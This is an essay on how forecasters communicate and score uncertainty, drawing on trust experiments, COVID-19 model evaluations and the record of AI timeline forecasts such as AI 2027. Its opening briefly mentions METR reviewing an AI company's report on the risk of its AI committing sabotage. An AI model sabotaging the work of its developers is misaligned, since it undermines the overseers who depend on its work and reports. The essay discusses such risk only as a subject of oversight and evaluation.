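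Someone other than the company should also judge the redactions. METR (2026) did part of this in March, when it received Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its AI and reviewed what the company had removed from the public version. A stronger arrangement would let the reviewer overrule a redaction, or at least publish a list of those it considered unjustified. Companies could also agree to release withheld measurements after a fixed delay. A year-old research technique is worth less to competitors, but by then the measurements may come too late to inform decisions.

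A public body could audit the evidence without publishing it. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, and it has no products to sell. But if it relied on a company's goodwill for access, it would have much the same problem as METR, so it would need a legal right to the records. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would remove the company's power to refuse access, but members of Congress would still need independent experts to interpret the records and a secure way to keep them from competitors.

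## Communicate uncertainty without losing the audience

Journalists often leave out uncertainty ranges, as Scripps News did with METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, and scientists often don't offer them, because both fear that admitting doubt makes them look incompetent. Psychologists have run experiments with tens of thousands of people to test whether that fear is justified. In most of these experiments, giving a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all, while a vague warning reduced it more. People who had heard a number stated confidently also lost more trust when it turned out to be wrong.

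### Ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the number with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

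The researchers then asked how much people trusted the number and its source. They measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the vague warning by 0.55. If answers follow a bell curve, 71% of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than a typical reader of the vague warning did. For a typical reader of the range, the figure was 56%, and 50% would mean no effect.

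Small changes in wording affected trust. One experiment tested seven ways of adding uncertainty to the news that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. A range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not detectably lower trust when it followed the central number, but it did lower trust when given alone. Writing "±99,000" also lowered trust, although the ± format did not do so significantly in a later experiment on migration. The word "estimated" did no detectable harm either, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty. A forecaster who writes "an estimated 2031" therefore probably tells most readers nothing about how uncertain the date is.

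On the BBC website, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as the other readers did. The readers were an easy audience, since they already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness above 5 out of 7.

### Projections and politics

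In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested whether people react differently to a projection than to a figure for the recent past. In May 2020 they showed 2,309 British adults either the average daily number of COVID-19 deaths over the past week (555, with a range of 439 to 698) or the number expected over the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). People generally thought the projection less certain than the current figure but trusted it no less. Adding the range didn't significantly change trust in either number.

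The same team ran a larger experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries. It concerned the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care, about 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with showing no uncertainty.

| | Range: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Vague warning: trust in number | Vague warning: trust in source |
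|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | +0.07 (not significant) | Not significant | −0.25 | Not significant |

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports contrary evidence from five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. People who saw a projection of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Kreps and Kriner accepted that a range may be more honest but wrote that it comes "at a cost of eroding public confidence". Criticism of the models from Democratic politicians also damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because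 people expected Democrats to defend the models.

The difference between facts and projections probably doesn't explain the conflict, since the British experiment compared the two directly. However, Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about the people who had produced the particular number. American arguments over the models were also fiercely partisan by then. Kerr and colleagues suggest that very wide ranges may reduce trust more, but the wide range in the unemployment experiment didn't have that effect. Until somebody repeats both designs on the same people, the American result is best taken as a warning about forecasts that have already become political.

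The wider literature mostly agrees with the British results. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no effect individually. But most of the studies used invented situations, and only seven were free of major flaws, such as including a "may" or an "about" in the text that was supposed to be certain. Nearly all measured trust immediately after people finished reading, according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026). Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, warn that the long-term effects may differ.

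People's existing beliefs may also affect how they react to uncertainty. In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, supporters and opponents of immigration reacted in much the same way. However, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers hypothesized that people lose trust when they are told that evidence they already agree with is uncertain. If that is right, a wide range could disappoint the readers who most wanted the forecast to be true.

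### When the number turns out to be wrong

Forecasters need to keep people's trust after they first revise a forecast, and an experiment that shows people only one text can't measure whether they do. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues gave 328 British adults an imaginary announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective, and half that it was between 50% and 70% effective. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, it was closer to 40% effective.

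Both groups trusted the government's representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both after the correction, but it fell further among people who had read the confident version, leaving their trust 0.34 standard deviations below the other group's. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further. The range seems to have helped even though 40% lay outside it.

The range may not explain the whole effect, because the two announcements in the experiment also differed in style. The confident speaker promised that the government would be able to lift restrictions, while the cautious one said that it might, and explained why the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. The result is still useful to forecasters, who choose the wording of a press release as well as its numbers.

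Other experiments support the result. Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 people in December 2020 and found that giving an interval for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness had little downside at first. When the outcome was worse than expected but still inside the interval, the interval partly protected confidence in the vaccine. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion in an experiment with 800 people about a health authority that had announced no link between a vaccine and heart inflammation. Kreps and Kriner also found that playing down uncertainty could raise support for a while, but that a later reversal could cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science.

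AI timelines change often, so the evidence on revisions matters more for them than the small immediate drawback some experiments found. A forecaster who expects to revise a date within months has good reason to publish a range with it.

### What modellers told Parliament in March 2022

The experiments don't show whether modellers should say which of their scenarios is most likely. At a hearing on 2 March 2022, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee put that question to Camilla Holten-Møller, who chaired Denmark's expert group for mathematical modelling. She said her group had named a central scenario once, for the Delta variant in the autumn, but the real peak had been higher. The group then stopped naming one. She preferred to narrow the range by adding better data.

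Medley told the same hearing that SPI-M-O had also made a forecast one September and got it wrong. It now deliberately left out probabilities, because nobody knew how dangerous a new variant was, what the government would do or how the public would react, and because ministers would concentrate on any scenario modellers pointed to and forget the others. Medley compared this to a savings plan, whose seller must show the results at several interest rates but is not allowed to say which rate to expect.

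Greg Clark, who chaired the hearing, asked whether this left ministers without the help they needed, since modellers must know better than lay people which outcomes are likely. Medley replied that the modellers' guesses might be 10% more accurate than other people's but would still be guesses. He conceded that nobody had tested whether modellers had an advantage.

Raghib Ali, an epidemiologist and hospital doctor at Cambridge, agreed with Clark. Ali said that a range from a few hundred deaths a day to 6,000, with no probabilities attached, was of little use to a decision-maker. He thought the modellers could have narrowed it to between 200 and 1,000 by 20 December 2021, when the Cabinet met. Before that meeting, he had advised a minister that the most likely outcome of the Omicron wave was the best case or something better, based on early clinical reports and on how people had behaved in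 earlier waves. He was right, though one success doesn't prove that his method is reliable.

Medley's argument is strongest where it concerns policy. Ministers choose the restrictions, so they have no use for a modeller's estimate of what they will choose. But modellers can assume a given set of restrictions and estimate how likely each outcome is under it. They can also put probabilities on a virus's severity and the public's caution, which ministers don't choose. Medley agreed that a panel of experts could have done this for the biology if there had been time. The savings plan is a poor comparison too, because its seller profits from an optimistic forecast.

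One wrong central scenario is also a weak reason to stop publishing central scenarios. A central estimate should be too low about half the time, so modellers should publish a range around it and state the chance that the outcome will fall outside that range. The Danish group came close to this. On 17 December 2021 it modelled Omicron as either equally severe as Delta or half as severe, and on 6 January it compared both versions with the hospital data and reported that the milder one was more likely. When modellers don't say how likely each scenario is, newspapers tend to choose which one to emphasise, as they did when they put the 6,000 figure on their front pages.

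Ed Humpherson, the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, was concerned instead with openness. His office expects a model's output to be as open as an official statistic, because in public debate both are simply numbers. It doesn't judge whether the model is good. He mentioned an estimate that Omicron would cause 200,000 infections a day, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter had called "number theatre". Officials released the reasoning behind it only after the regulator stepped in. Publishing a range wouldn't have removed that objection, because readers also need to know how the range was produced.

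### One distribution, several headlines

A timeline forecaster has more choices to make than a statistician reporting unemployment, because a skewed distribution has no obvious central number. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving within six years, a 24% chance of arriving in less than three, and a 24% chance of taking more than twelve. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fits these invented beliefs. The forecaster could publish any row of the table.

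| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2029, with an 11% chance |
| Median | Start of 2033 |
| 50% interval | January 2030 to October 2038 |
| 80% interval | August 2028 to August 2048 |
| 95% interval | November 2027 to August 2069 |
| Chance of arrival before 2030 | 24% |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 78% |

A newspaper could accurately report the same forecast as "AI milestone most likely in 2029", "Even odds by 2033" or "Milestone may take until 2048", and readers who saw all three headlines would think that three forecasters disagreed. The first headline sounds the most like a prediction, but it is the worst summary because the forecaster gives 2029 only an 11% chance.

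The 80% interval can also mislead because its midpoint, August 2038, is more than five years after the median. A reader who takes the midpoint as the central estimate will choose too late a date. This rules out "2038 ± 10 years", regardless of how the ± format affects trust.

The table also assumes that the milestone will eventually arrive. If the forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that it never will, and otherwise keeps the same beliefs, the median moves to mid-2034. The 80% interval then has no upper end, because that would be the date by which arrival is 90% likely, and the probability of arrival never exceeds 85%. A forecaster in this position should say "10% by this date, 50% by that one, and 15% never".

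### Choosing a format

Most readers are best served by a median followed by an 80% interval, since ranges did the least harm in the experiments when they came with a central number. A 95% interval here spans more than 40 years and depends mostly on the extreme tails, which forecasters know least about. A 50% interval looks precise but should miss the true value half the time. Whichever interval forecasters choose, they have to state how often it should miss. Van der Bles and colleagues described a 95% interval to their readers as running from a "minimum" to a "maximum", which is easy to understand but untrue, because the real value can lie outside it.

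Decision-makers usually need to know the chance of arrival before a particular date. A government that wants a safety rule in force by 2030 learns more from "24% before 2030" than from a median of 2033, which could wrongly suggest that it has three years to spare.

Words such as "likely" need numbers beside them because people interpret these words very differently. A fixed scale such as SPI-M-O's helps only the readers who look it up. Writing "likely (about 70%)" takes hardly any more space than writing "likely" alone.

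Presenting several scenarios side by side works well when someone can choose between them. An AI forecaster could publish one distribution for development at its current pace and another for a deliberate slowdown, each with its own median and interval. The forecaster needn't predict which policy governments will adopt. But leaving out the probabilities within each scenario would repeat the problem Ali described.

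Doubt about the model itself is the hardest uncertainty to communicate, and a simulation's interval leaves it out. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) report three experiments with 6,489 people. Labelling evidence as low quality made people trust and use it less. Saying that its quality was uncertain had a similar effect, and giving a reason made no difference. This reaction is correct if the evidence is weak, because a forecaster should want people to rely on a number only as much as the evidence supports, even if that means less trust.

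A forecaster can still put a number on doubts about the model. Suppose the forecaster in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the wrong form, and that in that case the chance of arrival before 2030 is only 5%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 18%. Publishing both the model's 24% and the overall 18% shows readers how much the forecaster distrusts the model. The 30% is a guess, but it is specific enough for readers to dispute, unlike the caveat that "all models have limitations".

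Reporting disagreement among experts also seems to reduce credibility. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found no study in which it had a positive effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) put the effect at −0.12 across the studies it combined, but found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09. AI forecasters can't honestly avoid this loss of credibility, because experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of dozens. Reporting only an average would look better until readers found the individual estimates.

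Applying these findings to AI involves some guesswork, because the experiments described above used unemployment, migration, vaccines and deaths from COVID-19. None of them tested reactions to an AI timeline or a probability of catastrophe. An unemployment range of 3.7% to 4.1% barely affects what a reader concludes, but an AI timeline of 2028 to 2048 might lead a reader to think the forecaster knows nothing. AI forecasters could test this by randomly assigning readers of a real forecast to see a median alone, a median with an interval, or the chance of arrival by several dates. They should ask readers what they think the forecast means and whether they trust it, then ask again after the next revision.

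### The wording of a 2026 forecast

The headline of the November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update" by Lifland and colleagues is firmer than its text. The rest of the title reads "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the summary says that a superhuman AI researcher "will likely arrive" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The title differs from the summary in three ways. It hedges only vaguely, with "looks like", and "will happen" outweighs that hedge. It omits the condition about a slowdown. It also describes a different event, since an intelligence explosion usually means a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI, while the summary forecasts a milestone that might start one. The group gives a more advanced milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

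The text's main sentence gives no number for "likely", so a reader can't tell whether it means 55% or 90%. It's unclear from the sentence with the 35% to 65% range whether the forecasters disagree with one another or each of them is unsure.

In other respects the post is more candid than most. It opens by admitting that the modelling may contain errors, though the group thinks they are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It lists the results of several methods, some of which point to 2028, separately from the forecasters' overall judgment. It also calls its analysis of why the group's earlier model went wrong "highly preliminary". But these qualifications are in the body of the post, and many people will see only the title, in a link or a social media feed.

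"Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, if companies don't slow down" would have been a more accurate title and no longer than the original. It is less exciting, and the group wanted attention because it believes the matter is urgent. But if the milestone arrives in 2029, critics will quote the original title, and the vaccine experiments suggest that readers will forgive a confident statement less easily than a cautious one.

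## Score forecasts against events and revise them in public

A forecaster who publishes a range also predicts how often outcomes will fall outside it, and later events can test that prediction. Calibration means that stated probabilities match results, so about 70% of the events a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Interval coverage is the same test for ranges, so 80% intervals should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Vague forecasts can pass both tests. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

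### How to score a range

Statisticians therefore use scores that also reward precision. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 10% forecast scores 0.81.

The interval score for a range is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. The table shows scores for two invented forecasters of weekly deaths and for a simple baseline, whose range for next week is this week's deaths plus or minus 35.

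| Week | Deaths | Baseline | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45–115 | 95–115 | 75–125 |
| 2 | 130 | 65–135 | 120–140 | 105–155 |
| 3 | 170 | 95–165 (missed by 5) | 140–160 (missed by 10) | 125–175 |
| 4 | 180 | 135–205 | 175–195 | 160–210 |
| 5 | 150 | 145–215 | 175–195 (missed by 25) | 155–205 (missed by 5) |
| Coverage | | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average score | | 80 | 90 | 60 |
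| Score relative to baseline | | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

The midpoints of A's ranges were off by 13 deaths a week on average, half the baseline's error of 26. A still scores worse than the baseline because its ranges were too narrow. Five weeks are too few to judge calibration, though, because a forecaster whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated will get three or fewer right out of five about a quarter of the time.

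### Why a successful warning gets a bad score

*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that a dire prediction can prompt the caution that lowers the death count. Suppose an epidemiologist warns that 100,000 people will die unless the public stays at home. If everyone ignores the warning and 100,000 die, the error is zero. If everyone heeds it and 10,000 die, the error is 90,000. Scoring the warning only by the deaths that followed would therefore rate it higher when it saved nobody than when people heeded it.

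The epidemiologist could avoid this problem by publishing a forecast for each response, such as 100,000 deaths without restrictions and 8,000 to 15,000 with them. If restrictions keep the public at home and 10,000 people die, the second forecast passes its test and the first remains untested. Forecasts for the next two or three weeks are less affected because they depend mostly on past infections.

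### IHME's bell curve

The best-known early American forecasts came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. In late March 2020 it began forecasting deaths and the hospital beds and ventilators each state would need. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, IHME's researchers distrusted models that simulate transmission, because most projected millions of deaths and couldn't account for how people and governments would respond. They instead fitted a curve to recorded deaths, which they thought were more reliable than case counts when tests were scarce.

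*Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, which used a similar method, gives the formula:

deaths up to day t = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final number of deaths, β is the day when daily deaths peak, and α sets how sharply they rise and fall. The function erf traces an S-shape from −1 to 1, so daily deaths follow a bell curve. Because the curve is symmetrical, half the deaths come after the peak. If a state has had 10,000 deaths by its peak, the formula gives a final total of 20,000, however slowly the real epidemic fades. IHME blended 13 copies of the curve, shifted in time, which allowed flatter shapes. But any such blend still falls to zero, and it doesn't represent people who have yet to catch the virus.

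In early April IHME's model projected about 60,000 American deaths by August. The country passed that number before the end of April. *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions* (Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian, 2020) reported that the model was often wrong both locally and nationally, and that its ranges tended to be too narrow.

IHME had chosen its curve-fitting method partly to allow for changes in behaviour, but the curve assumed that those changes would work and would last. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that IHME used the curve alone until 29 April. On 4 May it added a transmission model of the kind it had initially rejected, and after 26 May it replaced the curve-fitting stage as well.

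### What the Forecast Hub found

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams before the outcomes were known. The Hub asked teams to allow for any change in policy or behaviour so that their forecasts could be scored whatever happened, but most teams still made assumptions about both. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks. It used the weighted interval score, which combines the scores of several ranges from the same forecast. A baseline model for comparison assumed that deaths would stay at the latest week's level.

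| Model | 95% intervals that held | 50% intervals that held | Score relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| IHME's later model | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| Covid19Sim | 34% | 11% | 1.02 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

Covid19Sim's forecasts had the same flaw as forecaster A's, on a large scale. Its central estimates had 15% less error than the baseline's, but its ranges were so narrow that it scored slightly worse than the baseline. The model in the last row had reasonable coverage, but its central estimates had nearly three times the baseline's error. IHME's later model clearly beat the baseline, though its ranges were still much too narrow.

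The combined forecast, which the Hub built each week from all the eligible models, had the best overall score. It produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Of the 26 individual models, 17 beat the baseline. The combined forecast is the sensible choice for officials because they can't know in advance which team will forecast well in a given month.

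Accuracy fell quickly the further ahead teams forecast. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, the error was roughly three to four times as large. Models were least reliable when officials most needed them, because they tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking.

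Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow cases by some weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million case forecasts and found that during the growth of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% prediction intervals contained the actual number of cases less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of case models did no better than assuming no change. Combined forecasts had no general advantage in that comparison, so their success with deaths may not carry over to every quantity.

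### Did forecasting fail?

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) blamed poor early data, models in which everyone mixes equally, and calculations in which small errors compound. They also objected that the models counted COVID-19 deaths but ignored the harm that restrictions did to other patients and to the economy.

Some of the examples that Ioannidis and colleagues give are damning. The governor of New York planned for up to 140,000 hospital beds, but about 18,600 patients were in hospital when the demand for intensive care began to fall. An internal American government projection put deaths on 1 June at about 3,000, but 731 people died that day. Ioannidis and colleagues also cite *A case study in model failure?*, by Chin, Samia and colleagues, which examined four models of deaths in New York State, as evidence that forecasts did badly even one day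 ahead.

Other examples are weaker. Massachusetts General Hospital announced that lifting Georgia's restrictions gradually over the next month could result in more than 23,000 deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues compared this with the 896 deaths in the following month, but the month in the hospital's sentence referred to lifting the restrictions, not to the deaths. A Harvard doctor predicted that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September. The June 2020 draft by Ioannidis and colleagues listed this as doubtful because daily deaths had dropped since he made the prediction, but the country passed 200,000 on 22 September.

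A list of bad forecasts can't show how common they were. Nadella and colleagues searched more systematically and found 35 predictions of deaths from the 2014 Ebola epidemic, of which 25 were too high and only 13 came within 50% of the outcome. Twelve of the 35 were worst-case scenarios that assumed no intervention, and 11 of those were too high, as expected once help arrived. The bias was milder among the other 23, of which 14 were too high. Forecasters have also badly underestimated outbreaks. In 2009, they predicted at most 2,500 swine flu cases in the United States by June, but there were about 100,000.

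The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb replied that both the forecasters and their critics were mistaken. As *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains, Taleb rejects basing decisions on single-number forecasts of epidemics, because a few enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 outbreaks in 100 kill 1,000 people and one kills 10 million. The average is about 101,000 deaths, so a forecaster who correctly gives the average will be about 100 times too high in 99 cases out of 100. A forecaster can therefore have a long record of overprediction and still give sound warnings. Taleb also compared precautions to fire insurance, which people buy without predicting a fire.

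Ioannidis and colleagues answered that insurance makes sense only at a reasonable price, and that a long lockdown could do more harm than it prevented. They added that Taleb's data covered 72 famous epidemics and left out the countless small ones that nobody recorded. Both answers are fair, but neither justifies judging warnings about rare disasters by how often the disaster came. Ioannidis and colleagues agreed with Taleb that a single number is a poor summary, and recommended publishing full distributions and rechecking models as results arrive, both of which the Hub was already doing.

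### The 3.1 million deaths averted

Ioannidis and colleagues were most worried that scientists would cite the gap between predictions and outcomes as proof that lockdowns had worked. Their example was *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (*Nature*, June 2020). The Imperial College team estimated that interventions in 11 countries had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) by 4 May.

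The team estimated infections from recorded deaths. In its model, the number of people each case infected could change only on dates when a government introduced a measure. The team then reran the model with that number fixed at its starting value, which averaged 3.8, and subtracted the actual deaths from the deaths this run produced.

Most of the answer comes from that second run. The 11 countries had about 375 million inhabitants. With an R0 of 3.8, the final-size equation implies that 98% of them would catch the virus, and Report 9's fatality rate of 0.9% then gives about 3.3 million deaths. Subtracting the roughly 130,000 recorded deaths leaves about 3.2 million. The 3.1 million is therefore close to what this simple calculation gives if nobody in Europe changed their behaviour while hundreds of thousands of people died. The team acknowledged that people would have become more careful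 without being told to, and also noted that overwhelmed hospitals would have increased deaths.

Stefan Homburg and Christof Kuhbandner, two German academics, called the reasoning circular in a comment on the paper. If a model allows infections to slow only when a government acts, it will attribute any slowdown to government action, including one that had begun earlier. The Swedish researchers who later criticised the model in *Nature* accepted that the measures had reduced the spread, but argued that the data couldn't be used to work out how much each had contributed. Governments introduced several measures within a few weeks of one another, usually with lockdown last, so their effects overlap.

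Antibody surveys could test the model's estimate that 12 to 15 million people had been infected by 4 May, but no survey can test its estimate that the orders saved 3.1 million people. If people had stayed at home out of fear a few days before the orders came, the recorded deaths might have looked much the same, and the orders would have saved far fewer people. Later waves don't help much in testing the estimate, because by then people had changed their habits and some were immune. Homburg and Kuhbandner went too far in calling the effects illusory, since an early slowdown doesn't show that infections would have kept falling without a lockdown.

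### The record of AI forecasts

AI forecasters can now score their predictions too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with their scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later added a note that data up to July suggested about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

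The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph the group had circulated.

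Averaging the predictions by category gives an overall figure of 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters graded themselves, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. At 65%, the story's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

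Whether a pace of 65% counts as a failure depends on what others predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
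| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

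Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd judged *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. He was open about his own record, which included a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that kind by December 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, whereas a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

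Todd gives strong evidence that people underestimated AI progress, but the misses aren't independent. He attributes many of his own to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so that one error made his forecasts for several tests wrong. Three of his five formal forecasts landed inside his ranges, which is weak evidence about his calibration. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025, expecting 88% when the result was 81%.

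A forecast can look accurate on one measure and wrong on another. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. The successful predictions have also been mostly technical. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and concluded that its technical predictions had mostly held up, while its predictions about propaganda, censorship and politics mostly had not. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on politics, so a good record of predicting test scores is limited evidence for them.

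### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts more openly than almost anyone in the field. The table shows how two of its members' forecasts have changed. The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
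| August 2026 | Company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, largely because of corrections to the model, and then earlier during 2026. In August 2026, they wrote that their timelines had hardly changed and that better modelling had left them "somewhat more confident". They also published full ranges, so their forecasts can be scored. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the August milestone ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

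Kokotajlo's interval is about 3 years wide and Lifland's is about 43. Kokotajlo's will therefore score better unless the milestone arrives after about April 2034, when the penalty for missing would outweigh the advantage of the narrower range. The comparison shows what each of them was risking, but one event can't show who is the better forecaster. The comparison also penalises Lifland heavily for a far tail that matters little to anyone planning for the next decade.

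Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic, which described the speed-up that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance. In August the group had estimated that AI progress was behind *AI 2027*, but it now calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues produced new dates in several ways. In one, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. In another, they extended recent trends without using the full model and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

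Filtering the simulations is correct if the model is sound and the measurement is accurate. But the simulations that remain are ones the model rated very unlikely, and nobody had much reason to check how it behaved in those cases. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, either the model or the measurement may be wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 4% chance that the speed-up is really that large, and an outside reviewer would report such a speed-up in 80% of the cases where it was real and 10% of the cases where it wasn't. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer would report 32 real speed-ups and 96 false ones, so the forecaster should give a reported speed-up only a 25% chance of being real. A forecaster who started at 20% should give it a 67% chance. The group built its new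 dates on METR's estimate, so it in effect trusted that estimate over its own model. That may have been right, but it is a reason to distrust dates from the same model after filtering.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually think progress outside AI research will depend on things such as gathering data in other fields. METR's evidence doesn't bear on that view, so it shouldn't change it.

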